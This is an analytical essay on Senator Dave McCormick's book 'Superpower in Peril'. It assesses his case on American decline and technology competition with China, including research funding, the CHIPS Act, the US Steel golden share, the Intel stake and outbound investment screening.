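# Dave McCormick's "Superpower in Peril" and its argument on technology competition with China

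## The book and its case that America is in decline

*Superpower in Peril: A Battle Plan to Renew America* is a policy book by David McCormick, a Republican U.S. senator from Pennsylvania since January 2025. Center Street published it on 14 March 2023, nine months after McCormick conceded his first Senate race and six months before he announced his second. He argues that the United States is declining at home while the Chinese Communist Party carries out a plan to overtake it, above all in technology, and he sets out what a conservative government should do in response.

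McCormick graduated from West Point in 1987, served in the Gulf War and left the Army in 1992. He earned a doctorate at Princeton and then ran FreeMarkets, a Pittsburgh software company, until its sale in 2004. From October 2005 to August 2006 he was the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, the rules that forbid or license the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. He moved to the White House and then to the Treasury, where he was under secretary for international affairs during the financial crisis. In 2009 he joined Bridgewater Associates, one of the world's largest hedge funds, and he was its sole chief executive from 2020 until he resigned in January 2022 to run for the Senate. Donald Trump endorsed Mehmet Oz in the Republican primary and attacked McCormick over Bridgewater's business in China. McCormick lost by fewer than 1,000 votes. He ran again in 2024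 with Trump's endorsement and beat the Democratic incumbent, Bob Casey.

McCormick said in a spring 2023 podcast interview with Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, that he had started *Superpower in Peril* before he decided to run for the Senate and before the sitting senator, Pat Toomey, had announced his retirement. James M. Cunningham, an associate at Bridgewater, began writing it with him and later became a policy adviser to his campaign, according to the publisher's note on the 2024 paperback. The two had already co-written an essay in 2020 on economic statecraft, the use of economic tools for foreign policy.

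By the time it came out, the book was also an argument about the direction of the Republican Party. McCormick told Intercontinental Exchange that the party's traditional small-government creed had failed to meet people's needs. He thought the "populist pulse" of the Trump years had merit but had to be tied to conservative principles. His launch announcement, Newswire's *NEW BOOK*, promises the same combination, along with the inside story of the 2022 primary.

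### The argument, step by step

McCormick's case begins with problems at home. In an excerpt adapted for Fox News, he describes a country caught in a cycle of stalled productivity, increasingly inescapable poverty, decaying institutions and a military that is losing its innovative edge. He dates the peak of American power to about 1990, between the fall of the Berlin Wall and the Gulf War, and told Intercontinental Exchange that the country had been in decline for most of the time since. There he cited record debt, the highest inflation in 40 years, 60 per cent of Americans living paycheck to paycheck, and a smaller chance of climbing out of the lower half of society than at any time since the Second World War. His example of a decaying institution was the Army, which under President Biden published a climate strategy before its war-fighting strategy.

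Productivity and social mobility matter more to the case than inflation or public mood, because they change slowly and because a country that lacks both will struggle to pay for a long rivalry. Inflation was already easing when he spoke, with the annual rate down to around 5 per cent from a peak of about 9 per cent in mid-2022. The other figure he likes to cite, that 80 per cent of Americans think the country is on the wrong track, measures public mood.

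McCormick then turns to China. He recalls a June 2006 speech near Pittsburgh in which he warned that China got roughly 90 per cent of its software through theft of intellectual property, and he says he spent the next year pushing for tougher export controls. He ran export controls for only two more months, so he must have done most of that pushing from his White House post. In his account, both parties in Washington wrongly bet that open markets would make China freer and friendlier. China instead built the world's largest navy, stole hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of American intellectual property, and put itself at the centre of global supply chains.

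McCormick's argument depends heavily on how one reads Beijing's motives. He told Intercontinental Exchange that he and Bridgewater's founder, Ray Dalio, disagreed about this. McCormick believes that China's leaders intend to displace the United States and that American toughness is a response to that, so he doesn't attribute the conflict to misunderstanding on both sides. Someone who thinks the two governments are feeding each other's fears could accept every fact in the previous paragraph and still worry that a "battle plan" would make things worse.

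The third step in McCormick's argument is that America has no plan of its own. He credits Trump with confronting China's trade practices and Congress with acting to protect American technology, and he calls the new spending on semiconductors necessary, but he sees no single strategy that joins these measures together. This seems overstated, since the Biden administration issued a national security strategy centred on China in October 2022 and restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers the same month. One can fairly call that strategy inadequate, or say that it neglected the domestic half of the problem, which is closer to McCormick's real complaint. He told Intercontinental Exchange that the country needed to "go to the gym at home", and that this work had nothing to do with what China does.

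McCormick writes that neither America's decline nor its survival as a superpower is inevitable, and that the outcome depends on the choices Americans make next.

### China's lead in 37 of 44 technologies

While promoting the book, McCormick told Intercontinental Exchange that an independent Australian think tank had found China ahead in 37 of 44 technologies critical to the economy and national security. The figure comes from *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues, 2023), a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) funded by the US State Department and an American group, the Special Competitive Studies Project. The report cannot have shaped the book, since ASPI's *Our Reports* dates the report's first edition to 1 March 2023, two weeks before the book was published.

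The tracker counts research papers. Gaida and colleagues searched a large database of scholarly publications and found 2.2 million papers from 2018 to 2022 across all the technologies. For each technology, they kept the 10 per cent with the most citations. They split the credit for each paper equally among its authors, then split each author's share among that author's employers. If a paper has five authors and one of them works at two universities, each university gets a tenth of the credit for that author's work. The country with the largest share of the credit counts as the leader in that technology. As a check, they calculated each country's H-index, a score that combines the number of papers with how often other researchers cite them.

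Chinese institutions published the most highly cited papers in 37 fields. McCormick dropped the word "research" when he quoted this finding. Michael Allen, a former National Security Council official, kept the word in his review, *David McCormick's Superpower in Peril offers a blueprint for out-competing China* (Washington Examiner, 2023).

China produced 48 per cent of the highly cited papers on advanced aircraft engines, a category that includes hypersonics, and the United States produced 12 per cent. Yet Gaida and colleagues cite reports that Chinese-made jet engines were unreliable, and note that China depended entirely on American and Swedish firms for the steel in the engines' bearings. Building an engine takes tacit knowledge that papers don't convey. The tracker also can't measure classified research or how quickly an invention reaches the market. The United States still led in seven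 fields, including such important ones as chip design and fabrication, high performance computing, quantum computing and space launch.

Using papers to predict technology has a further problem. Gaida and colleagues justify the method with evidence that patents refer to 80 per cent of the most-cited 0.01 per cent of papers, 60 per cent of the top 0.1 per cent and 40 per cent of the top 1 per cent. The link weakens quickly as less-cited papers are included, and the tracker counts the top 10 per cent, because a 1 per cent cut left too few papers in some fields. Zhang (2023), in *Chinese tech dominance more myth than reality*, objects that citations are a poor measure of quality and that counting self-citations favours large organisations. Gaida and colleagues partly agree, conceding that researchers tend to cite their compatriots, which helps any country that publishes a lot.

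None of these objections explains away the trend. Coughter, summarising the tracker's 2024 edition, reports that the United States led in 60 of 64 technologies in 2003–2007 and China led in 57 in 2019–2023. The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2026) puts China first in 69 of 74 technologies for 2021–2025. ASPI sees a high risk of monopoly in 41 of them, up from 33 a year earlier. A high risk means that China publishes more than three times as much highly cited research as its nearest rival and has at least eight of the world's ten leading institutions.

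One of China's newest leads is in natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, although American companies still make the strongest public language models. ASPI states that the tracker measures research effort, not a country's current technological level. According to *Research*, ASPI's page of common questions, the institute is still working on adding patents and will add 2026 papers next June. The numbers support McCormick's case as a warning about the 2030s, but not as a description of who was ahead in 2023, which is how he used them.

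### The Reagan precedent

McCormick argues from history that decline can be reversed. He told Intercontinental Exchange that America had come back from the edge in the Civil War, before the Second World War and after the 1970s, and he relies mostly on the last example. In his account, inflation in 1979 was 16 per cent, drivers queued for petrol, and four in five Americans thought the country was on the wrong track. The next spring, eight servicemen died in the failed attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran. By 1983 inflation was under control, the economy was "on fire", and the military build-up that he believes ended the Cold War was under way. He credits Ronald Reagan's leadership and policies for the change. The American Spectator's review of the book, *David McCormick*, quotes a passage on the "playbook" he takes from Reagan: faith in the American people, economic and military strength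 as the basis of influence, and leadership abroad that makes the country stronger at home.

Paul Volcker, whom Jimmy Carter chose to head the Federal Reserve in 1979, deserves at least as much credit as Reagan for the clearest success in this story, the defeat of inflation. Volcker's high interest rates brought inflation down by causing a deep recession, and unemployment stayed above 10 per cent until the summer of 1983. Reagan deserves credit for standing by this painful monetary policy, but nothing in McCormick's agenda resembles it.

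Josh King, who interviewed McCormick for Intercontinental Exchange, suggested that renewal was easier when America's rival was a Soviet Union fumbling from one leader to the next. McCormick replied that America is still in a much stronger position than China, which has an ageing population, huge debts and a political system that needs constant policing. He sees no contradiction between this and his alarm, because he thinks China is acting with more purpose despite its weaker position. His view is coherent, though it makes the threat sound less existential than he says it is elsewhere.

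The book's notes also cite the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who looked back in 1988 over a series of panics about American decline and wrote that the ultimate test of a great power is its ability to renew itself. An essay in Phenomenal World (2026) describes the first of these panics, in the late 1950s, when Western elites feared that the Soviet economy would outgrow the American one. Their faith in Soviet growth proved unfounded, but the American economy really was weak, with industrial output and private employment both falling between mid-1953 and mid-1958. Repeated recoveries like this can mean that Americans respond well to alarms, or that some of the alarms were exaggerated. Huntington leaned towards the first reading and thought that the fear of decline helped prevent it. On either reading, one recovery under Reagan is weak support for the claim that the right leader with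 the right agenda can produce another.

### The Renewal Agenda and the race for talent

The book has three parts. In the first, McCormick makes his case about American decline and exceptionalism. The second, "The Renewal Agenda", sets out his domestic programme for winning three "races", for talent, technology and data. The third, "Leading Renewal", covers confronting China, repairing institutions such as the military and large corporations, and the kind of leader who could do this.

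McCormick puts talent first because, in a line that The American Spectator quotes, "our people are our greatest strategic advantage." His main proposal for schools is school choice, which lets public money follow each pupil to the school the parents pick. He defended it to Intercontinental Exchange mostly on grounds of fairness, arguing that wealthy parents can already choose and that working-class and minority families often can't. The pandemic let parents watch their children's lessons, many disliked what they saw, and states such as Arkansas, Iowa and Florida were already passing school choice laws. He also complained that too much of the past decade's school spending had gone to administration. School choice would take a long time to help in a technology race. A five-year-old who changed schools in 2023 will finish a first degree in about 2040, and McCormick's excerpt warns of a possible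 attack on Taiwan by the middle of the 2020s.

Technical training would work faster. McCormick thinks the country has oversold the four-year degree, and he told Intercontinental Exchange that he would steer veterans' benefits and Pell grants, the main federal grants for poorer students, towards community colleges and two-year courses. He had in mind jobs in manufacturing and fracking. This addresses his concern about social mobility more directly than the one about China, though new factories need technicians.

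Skilled immigration is the proposal most closely linked to research. Gaida and colleagues found that authors with postgraduate training in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand wrote a fifth of China's highly cited papers. Most were probably Chinese nationals who went home, and a country competing for talent might prefer to keep them. McCormick wants a secure border, but he told Intercontinental Exchange that the dispute over it should not block reform of legal immigration, and that skilled immigrants do not displace American workers. Allen, in the Washington Examiner, notes that the book endorses parts of Trump's merit-based immigration plan. Trump had held up Canada as the model. According to The Walrus, a Canadian magazine, the United States chose about 12 per cent of its new permanent residents for their skills, compared with 58 per cent in Canada.

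The American immigration system has room for improvement. Neufeld (2025), in *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy*, found that employers were registering for more than three times the legal limit of H-1B visas, the main temporary permit for skilled workers, and that the government was handing them out at random. Congress had barely changed the rules for permanent residence since 1990.

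"Canada", however, can mean two different policies. The first is a points system that scored applicants on education, work experience and language, and admitted those with the highest scores, whatever their trade. The second dates from 2023, the year McCormick's book came out, when the Canadian government gave itself the power to override that ranking and pick people for particular jobs. Green, Oreopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *How We Subverted our Skills Based Immigration System*, regard the change as sabotage of a system the world admired. Annual admissions are capped, and Oreopoulos and Skuterud argue in *Once the envy of the world, Canada's immigration system now lies dismantled* that each construction labourer who gets priority therefore takes a place from a computer science graduate.

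McCormick told Intercontinental Exchange that the Canadian model involves "zeroing in on particular skills" that the economy most needs. That description fits Canada's newer policy at least as well as its older one, but the older policy looks like the better guide for competing in advanced technology. The United States also limits employment-based green cards. Neufeld puts the limit at 140,000 a year, with most going to workers' spouses and children and a backlog of more than a million. Applying a points test to the same 140,000 would change who gets in but have little effect on how many.

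## How government should fund technology, and what reviewers said

McCormick would expand government's role most in technology. He wants Washington to spend more on basic research, which seeks knowledge without a product in mind, and to use tax breaks and joint investment to draw private money into fields that matter to national security. But he doesn't want officials to pick the winning companies. His slogan for this balance is "Outcompete China, don't be China," which Michael Allen quotes in his review for the Washington Examiner.

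### Research, tax breaks and a public fund

Funding basic research is the easiest of these proposals to defend. A company rarely captures all the benefit of a discovery it pays for, because its rivals can learn from it too, so companies fund less basic research than the country could use. Government fills much of the gap. In *A new policy agenda*, a chapter of the 2020 essay on economic statecraft, McCormick, Luftig and Cunningham put the federal share of basic research funding at about 42 per cent. Businesses paid for 85 per cent of development, the later work of turning knowledge into products.

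McCormick told Intercontinental Exchange that America spends about half as much on basic research, as a share of GDP, as it did in 1950. This is wrong. The National Science Foundation's official series starts in 1953, when spending on basic research from all sources was about 0.1 per cent of GDP. By the early 2020s it was about 0.5 per cent, and the federal part alone was about 0.2 per cent. He may have been thinking of all federal research and development spending, which peaked at nearly 1.9 per cent of GDP in 1964 and has since fallen to around 0.7 per cent.

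That is roughly where federal spending stood in 1953. In September 2025, McCormick said at an event transcribed in Hudson Institute's *Industry, Security, and Community* (2025) that the research budget was at 1950 levels as a share of GDP. This was closer to the truth, though he still applied the comparison to basic research. He thought the budget should be "dramatically higher". A few months earlier, Trump's budget had proposed cutting the National Science Foundation by more than half.

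According to Allen, the book calls for research funding closer to Cold War levels. Returning to the 1964 peak would cost more than $300 billion a year, and much of the money in 1964 went to the Moon programme and weapons, not basic science. More research alone also wouldn't win a race with China, because Chinese engineers can read American papers. American companies would have to turn the results into products faster.

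Tax incentives work at that later stage. McCormick and his co-authors wanted Congress to enlarge the tax credit for research and development, which was smaller than in most rich countries. A tax credit lets companies choose their own projects, so officials don't have to. But a general credit can't steer money towards chips and away from video games, and it does little for a start-up that has no profits to tax. The 2020 essay concedes that "there is no substitute for cash" and cites SpaceX, which got about half its funding in its first ten years from NASA.

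Allen reports that the book endorses an American Innovation Fund, a public-private vehicle that would offer cheap capital to companies in strategic sectors. In an endorsement on the publisher's page, the historian Niall Ferguson lists a National Innovation Council among the book's proposals but doesn't describe it. The 2020 essay had called for a formal process to set priorities and choose sectors, which such a council could handle. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed a similar fund for technologies too risky for ordinary project finance, and it also promises that its fund would not pick winners.

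The 2020 essay also suggests first-loss funds, in which government absorbs losses before private investors do. In a hypothetical example, a fund raises $20 million from government and $80 million from private investors, and puts it all into battery companies. If the holdings end up worth $85 million, the government loses $15 million and the private investors get all their money back. If they end up worth $60 million, the government loses its whole $20 million and the private investors lose $20 million, which is 25 per cent of their investment instead of the 40 per cent they would have lost without the protection. If the holdings grow to $150 million and the contract splits gains in proportion to investment, private investors make $40 million and the government makes $10 million.

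In this example, $20 million of public money helps to bring in $80 million of private money, and fund managers choose the companies. The managers have a reason to take risks because their private investors collect four-fifths of any gains and bear none of the first $20 million of losses. The fund is meant to encourage some extra risk-taking, but it is harder to know whether the private investors would have put up their money anyway. If so, the government has given them free insurance. In a footnote, McCormick and colleagues compare first-loss funds to the "guiding funds" that the Chinese Communist Party set up to attract private investment into technology, so this tool does little to distinguish the American approach from the Chinese one.

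### Six principles, applied to 5G

McCormick, Luftig and Cunningham set out six principles in the full 2020 essay, *Economic Might, National Security, and the Future of American Statecraft*, to keep government from making a habit of picking winners and losers. Their main example of a sector that needed help was 5G, the mobile network technology in which China's Huawei was outpacing its competitors. Here is how each principle applies to 5G as it stood in 2020.

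| Principle | Does 5G meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Support sectors where the winner takes most of the market, or where moving first brings a large advantage | Yes, on the essay's account. It warned that Huawei could become the world's only supplier. |
| 2. Develop young technologies that cost little to back and could pay off hugely | No. Phone companies were already selling 5G service in 2019. |
| 3. Support strategic sectors in which rival states heavily subsidise their firms | Yes. Huawei had received huge subsidies and could offer its customers cheap finance. |
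| 4. Develop technologies of great strategic importance, such as dual-use ones | Yes. A hostile supplier could get at the data on the network, including military data. |
| 5. Spend what it takes to harness private investment and market forces | Hard to do. No large American company made the main radio equipment, so there was little private investment to build on. |
| 6. Remember that other tools may work better than research money | Partly. Washington could also cut off Huawei's supplies and persuade allies not to buy from it. |

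The essay leaves it unclear whether a sector must meet all of the first four principles or only one. 5G, the essay's own example, would fail if all four were required. If one is enough, the principles exclude very little. All ten industries that were promised state support in China's "Made in China 2025" plan could qualify under the third principle alone.

The first principle also conflicts with the aim of not picking winners. Winner-take-all markets have few companies, so helping the sector means helping one or two firms. Huawei's main competitors in 5G were Sweden's Ericsson and Finland's Nokia. The essay's proposal that Washington "promote alternatives" to Huawei meant in practice backing these two or betting on a newcomer. The monopoly it warned of hasn't emerged. Ericsson and Nokia still sell 5G networks, though bans on Huawei's equipment in many rich countries helped them.

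Much of this list reappears in the book. Allen reports that the book proposes limiting support to sectors with heavily subsidised foreign firms, critical technology and an advantage for whoever moves first. He also mentions "high-reward, low-risk" projects, a phrase the essay used for early-stage research, where each bet is small and a failure costs little. McCormick and his co-authors wrote in the essay that government would have to accept failure, and that clear criteria, transparency and oversight could reduce cronyism only "somewhat".

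### The CHIPS Act and Operation Warp Speed

McCormick supports the goal of the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American semiconductor manufacturing. He told Intercontinental Exchange that the whole industry had moved offshore, and that 90 per cent of the semiconductors America needs come from a place 90 miles from mainland China. This exaggerated a real danger. Taiwan made about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, but the United States still had about an eighth of the world's chipmaking capacity.

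McCormick complains that government should be doing far more basic research. The CHIPS Act authorised large increases in federal science budgets, but Congress then provided much less than it had authorised, so his complaint is fair about the later budgets but weaker about the law.

He also objects that the law directs money to specific companies, which he regards as traditional industrial policy. Its $39 billion in manufacturing grants does go to specific companies, but the law also created a 25 per cent tax credit for building chip plants, open to any company without certain ties to China and other adversaries. The credit is close to what McCormick says he wants. Allen writes that the book dismisses the package as a one-off subsidy with limited tax relief, so McCormick seems to object to the credit's size.

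Last, he objects to the conditions that the Commerce Department attached to the money. He mentioned health care and diversity, and called such demands "exactly the problem with industrial policy", because each one leads to another. The department's main rules, published on 28 February 2023, two weeks before the book came out, required companies seeking the largest grants to plan childcare for their workers. One can defend childcare as a way to recruit people for the new plants, but McCormick is right that a government handing out billions will be tempted to add other goals.

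McCormick said in spring 2023, before the Commerce Department had awarded any manufacturing grants, that the law had failed in its execution. Scissors (2025), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, concludes that the law was "unambiguously successful in boosting private investment". He still counts waste, corruption and distorted markets among the known drawbacks of industrial policy, and thinks it is worthwhile only under certain conditions. Scissors's verdict is better than McCormick's because he had two more years of evidence.

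As a warning, McCormick cited Solyndra, a solar-panel maker that went bankrupt in 2011 after receiving a federal loan guarantee of about $535 million. The example is odd because he had argued in a 2020 essay that government should accept failure. The Energy Department also lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid it early, so Solyndra alone gives an incomplete picture of the department's lending.

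McCormick's preferred model is Operation Warp Speed, which the Trump administration launched in May 2020 to speed up the development of Covid-19 vaccines. In Allen's summary of the book, the programme worked because government set the goal, relaxed the regulatory process and provided the money, while companies supplied the ingenuity. American Affairs' *Inside Operation Warp Speed* also considers the programme a success, but calls it a "validation of industrial policy", which McCormick says he opposes.

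Warp Speed doesn't fit a literal rule against picking winners. Officials chose a handful of companies, including Moderna, Johnson & Johnson, AstraZeneca and Novavax, and signed contracts worth billions of dollars with them. They backed three vaccine technologies, with at least two companies working on each, rather than betting on a single winner. Several of these efforts didn't succeed in time. Novavax didn't get American authorisation until 2022, and AstraZeneca never got it. Pfizer took no federal money for development, but the government ordered 100 million doses, which it would pay for only if regulators authorised the vaccine.

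One rule that fits Warp Speed is to back several competitors and pay for results. This works best when government is the customer, as it is for pandemic vaccines, rockets and weapons. It is harder to apply to a chip factory, which needs decades of orders from private buyers and has no point at which the job is done. McCormick returned to the idea of government as customer in a July 2026 speech on AI, which his Senate office published as *Senator McCormick Unveils Vision for American AI Leadership*. He praised the mobilisation for the Second World War, in which Washington set the objective, "opened the order books" and "let builders build".

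### Milton Friedman and the reviewers

In part of the book, McCormick considers what the free-market economist Milton Friedman would say about government funding of technology. He told Intercontinental Exchange that Friedman would probably argue against him, and that his own reply was "Hey, we're losing."

This argument is incomplete. Friedman argued against industrial policy because officials have less information than markets do and companies will lobby them for favours. Falling behind China doesn't make officials better informed, and a sense of emergency helps lobbyists get what they want. Allen finds a stronger argument in the book, which is that Chinese subsidies have already distorted these markets, so leaving them alone doesn't produce the result that free competition would. Friedman also accepted national defence as a job for government, which would justify some spending on military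 technology but wouldn't show that a particular fund will spend the money well. McCormick and Friedman would have disagreed even about the research budget, since Friedman wrote in 1981 that government should stop funding science through the National Science Foundation.

Allen is the more enthusiastic reviewer. He calls the book "more blueprint than bromide" and thinks it carefully defines the roles of government and business, which he considers helpful to Republicans. He lists McCormick's safeguards against crony capitalism approvingly but doesn't ask whether they would work.

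The American Spectator, a conservative magazine, published a mostly warm review that calls McCormick's vision "deeply appealing" but finds a "hole" in the Renewal Agenda. McCormick says he opposes cronyism, but he also wants government to help businesses in areas vital to security. The reviewer wonders whether a small amount of government help can avoid cronyism, or whether only a complete separation of government and business would, and suggests that for some readers this problem may overturn the whole plan.

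The Spectator identifies the argument's weakest point but sets too high a standard, because complete separation is impossible for a government that buys aircraft carriers. It is more useful to ask who chooses the recipients and whether anyone can check their reasons. The 2020 essay promises transparency and oversight in general terms but doesn't say who would enforce them.

Both reviews come from conservative publications. Critical or non-conservative reviews are hard to find and may not exist. The publisher's page carries praise from Ferguson, as well as the radio host Mark Levin, the former national security adviser H.R. McMaster, the former intelligence director John Ratcliffe and Marillyn Hewson, who used to run the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Publishers collect endorsements to sell books, so this praise is weak evidence that the proposals would work.

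### US Steel and Intel

In McCormick's first year in the Senate, the Trump administration took new powers over one large company and a stake in another.

Japan's Nippon Steel agreed in December 2023 to buy Pittsburgh-based US Steel. President Biden blocked the sale, and Trump also opposed it. McCormick had worried about foreign ownership too, but local steelworkers told him they wanted the deal. Troy (2025), in *Chat with Trump at wrestling match helped salvage U.S. Steel deal*, recounts how McCormick raised the deal with Trump while they sat together for two hours at the college wrestling championships in March 2025, and later argued for it at the White House. Trump cleared the nearly $15 billion purchase on 13 June. In return, the companies agreed to give the US government a perpetual "golden share", which carries veto rights (Fortune, 2025).

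McCormick had announced the main terms on television in May. He said US Steel would have an American chief executive and a mostly American board, according to AP (2025). The Hill's *US government will have veto power over US Steel decisions* quotes him as saying Washington would approve some directors and could "ensure production levels aren't cut".

The golden share gives government a say in decisions without supplying any money, which is nearly the reverse of a first-loss fund, where public money backs decisions left to private investors. A power to prevent production cuts also looks like the kind of political mandate McCormick disliked in the CHIPS Act. When the Hudson Institute asked him about it in September 2025, he replied that it wasn't so unusual. He had often chaired the working group of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment, and earlier deals had also come with national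 security agreements. But a permanent veto over how much steel a company makes goes well beyond the usual promises about sensitive data and board membership.

At the same event McCormick gave his fullest account of when government should get involved in private business. He said that either the national security stakes must be clear and meaningful, with a high threshold, or a true market failure must have huge consequences for the country. He suggested nuclear power as a possible example of such a failure. He warned that almost anything can count as national security now that so much technology is dual-use, and that more government involvement means more crony capitalism. He still found first-loss funding and similar devices the most appealing method, and he credited the idea to the book.

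McCormick wanted rules that Republicans would accept even with Democrats in charge. The golden share has trouble meeting that standard. Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, said in NPR's *A look at the 'golden share' agreement* (2025) that a future administration could use it to push the company into low-carbon steel. Tucker would welcome that, but McCormick probably would not. Tucker also saw a risk of corruption if Trump's appointees could dictate the company's investments. McCormick was open about the politics. He told the Hudson audience that he had wanted, "very selfishly", to protect jobs near Pittsburgh, and that he had told Trump the deal was for the working families who elected him. Fighting for local jobs is part of a senator's work, but it is also how industrial policy becomes political, as the 2020 essay had warned.

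The administration went further with Intel, the American chipmaker. On 22 August 2025 Trump announced that Intel had agreed to give the government a 10 per cent stake, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Trump says Intel agreed to give the government 10% of the chipmaker*. The government paid by converting grants it had already given or promised, most of them under the CHIPS Act, and received no board seat. The American Prospect (2025), a left-leaning magazine, found in a company filing that the deal also released Intel from its CHIPS Act obligations as far as the law allowed, including those on apprenticeships and share buybacks.

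The deal therefore removed the conditions that McCormick had objected to in 2023, but made his other objection, to money for specific companies, much more serious. Fox Business' *Republicans clash over Trump's Intel stake* quotes Senator Rand Paul calling the deal a "terrible idea" and another Republican arguing that taxpayers should get shares when a company asks for their money. Democratic Senator Chris Coons told Semafor that he could accept warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price, but that government ownership moved the country towards nationalising business.

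McCormick doesn't seem to have taken a public position on the government's stake in Intel. He didn't mention Intel when he spoke at the Hudson Institute less than four weeks after Trump announced the stake, though he said he had been discussing chips that day and that the questions weren't easy. Advanced chips easily pass his national security test, but buying a tenth of one company is much closer to picking a winner than anything he recommended.

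Intel was an early case. By November 2026, Washington owned stakes in 40 companies, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026), which describes the stakes as bids for control with no exit plan. *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026) reports that progressives are already considering how to use such stakes for their own goals after the 2028 election.

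McCormick has objected to at least one plan of this kind, Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to take half of the AI industry's equity. In his July 2026 speech, McCormick said this would "cripple the engine of American prosperity". He preferred voluntary ways of giving more Americans a share in the industry. Intel's deal was voluntary in that the company agreed to it, but Trump had called for its chief executive to resign two weeks earlier.

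## Limits on trade and investment with China

Research money and tax breaks would help American companies move faster. McCormick also wants Americans to stop helping their Chinese rivals. In the excerpt adapted for Fox News, McCormick lists five steps for changing the relationship:

1. Extend the Trump administration's approach to fair trade.
2. Depend less on China and make supply chains secure.
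3. Stop American companies from paying for China's military build-up, its technological ambitions and its human rights abuses.
4. Protect American innovation, and hold China accountable for theft and other abuses.
5. Work with friends and allies to out-innovate China.

The first step had a poor record by the time the book came out. Trump's tariffs led to a deal in January 2020 in which China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. It bought none of the extra, and the pandemic explains only part of the shortfall. The fourth step is vague. McCormick told Intercontinental Exchange that China must answer for bad behaviour, and his main example was Covid-19. He complained that people had dismissed the possibility of a laboratory leak as a conspiracy theory, but he didn't name a penalty.

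The second and third steps are more specific, and Congress has since turned much of the third into law.

### Strategic decoupling

McCormick calls the second step strategic decoupling, which means ending American dependence on China for goods vital to security while continuing other trade. He described it to Intercontinental Exchange as concentric circles. The innermost circle holds goods that he thinks no foreign country should control, least of all China. He put semiconductors and medicines there and wants to bring their production to the United States.

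McCormick thinks Americans can safely go on selling some goods to China. While campaigning, he met a Harley-Davidson supplier that makes rear racks for motorcycles and does 80 per cent of that business with China. He thinks this trade is "probably okay". He would also sell China natural gas, because that would make China depend on America. He opposes a complete break with China, which he thinks would be very difficult and do enormous economic damage.

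The gas example is weaker than it looks, because a customer depends on a supplier only if it can't easily buy elsewhere. China put a 15 per cent tariff on American liquefied natural gas in February 2025 and stopped importing it within weeks, since it could buy from Qatar, Australia and Russia instead.

Rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, are a case of real dependence on China. Wilse-Samson, in *Global Supply Chains and Critical Infrastructure*, gives four conditions for a "strategic chokepoint": a few places or firms dominate production, substitutes are technically difficult, important industries need the product, and new capacity takes a long time to build. Rare earths meet all four, while motorcycle racks meet none, and China processes roughly 85 per cent of the world's supply of rare earths. When China began to require export licences for several of them in April 2025, a shortage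 of magnets soon forced Ford to close a Chicago plant for a week. That November, Washington suspended one of its own new export control rules for a year, as part of a truce in which China suspended some of its limits on rare earths. McCormick's inner circle is a sensible idea, but this episode suggests that the United States should have ended its dependence on China within that circle before starting a trade fight.

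Semiconductors fit the scheme less well, because America's most serious dependence is on Taiwan. McCormick's figure of 90 per cent is right only for the most advanced chips. It matches the share of chips at 5 nanometres and below that Wilse-Samson attributes to one Taiwanese company, TSMC. These chips go into phones and AI servers, while cars, household appliances and most weapons use older types, which many countries make.

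Only factories outside Taiwan can protect chip supplies from a blockade of the island, so buying less from China would not help. TSMC has made some advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024. Strategic decoupling in McCormick's sense would help most with older chips, because China is quickly adding capacity to make them.

### Outbound investment screening

CFIUS, the U.S. committee that reviews foreign investment, checks whether a foreign buyer would gain control of sensitive American technology, data or property. Outbound investment screening is meant to keep American money from helping a hostile country develop dangerous technology.

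McCormick told Intercontinental Exchange he found it "shocking" that Silicon Valley venture capital firms were investing in Chinese AI companies whose main customer was the Chinese military or the Communist Party. He wanted a "reverse CFIUS" to review such deals and stop them.

There is good reason to single out venture capital, because it provides more than money, which China already has plenty of. A venture capital firm also gives a young company advice, introductions to customers and engineers, and a reputation that attracts other investors. An American pension fund that buys shares in a Chinese company on a stock exchange provides none of this, and it usually pays another shareholder, not the company. The main objection is that American venture investment in China had already fallen far below its 2018 peak by the time McCormick spoke, and Chinese state funds could replace some of what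 remained.

The idea dates from at least 2021, when Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Bob Casey, the Democrat whom McCormick later beat, proposed a screening law. Their milder version, which would only have required investors to tell the government about certain deals, passed the Senate by 91 votes to 6 in July 2023 (Cornyn, Congressional Record, 2025). Congress left it out of that year's final defence act.

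On 9 August 2023 President Biden, acting without Congress, signed an executive order on American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The Treasury's rule implementing the order took effect on 2 January 2025. It bans some investments and requires investors to report others. The ban extends to investments in Chinese companies developing AI for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, including the companies McCormick had complained about.

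The rule is still not quite a reverse CFIUS, because no committee examines deals in advance. Investors must decide for themselves whether a deal is legal, and they can report a permitted one up to 30 days after completing it. This is cheaper and faster than case-by-case review, but it relies on investors to investigate their Chinese partners honestly. The rule also exempts publicly traded shares.

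In March 2025 Cornyn introduced the FIGHT China Act to give this system a firmer legal basis. McCormick was one of about a dozen senators who joined in introducing it, according to *Slotkin joins Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan Bill to Cut Off U.S. Investment*, from Sen. Elissa Slotkin's office. Congress put a version into the annual defence act, which Trump signed in December 2025. According to *Cornyn, Cortez Masto, Colleagues’ Outbound Investment Measures Signed into Law* (2025), from Sen. John Cornyn's office, the new law adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the list of technologies and covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and the Maduro regime in Venezuela. It also allows sanctions on Chinese entities that work with China's military and intelligence services.

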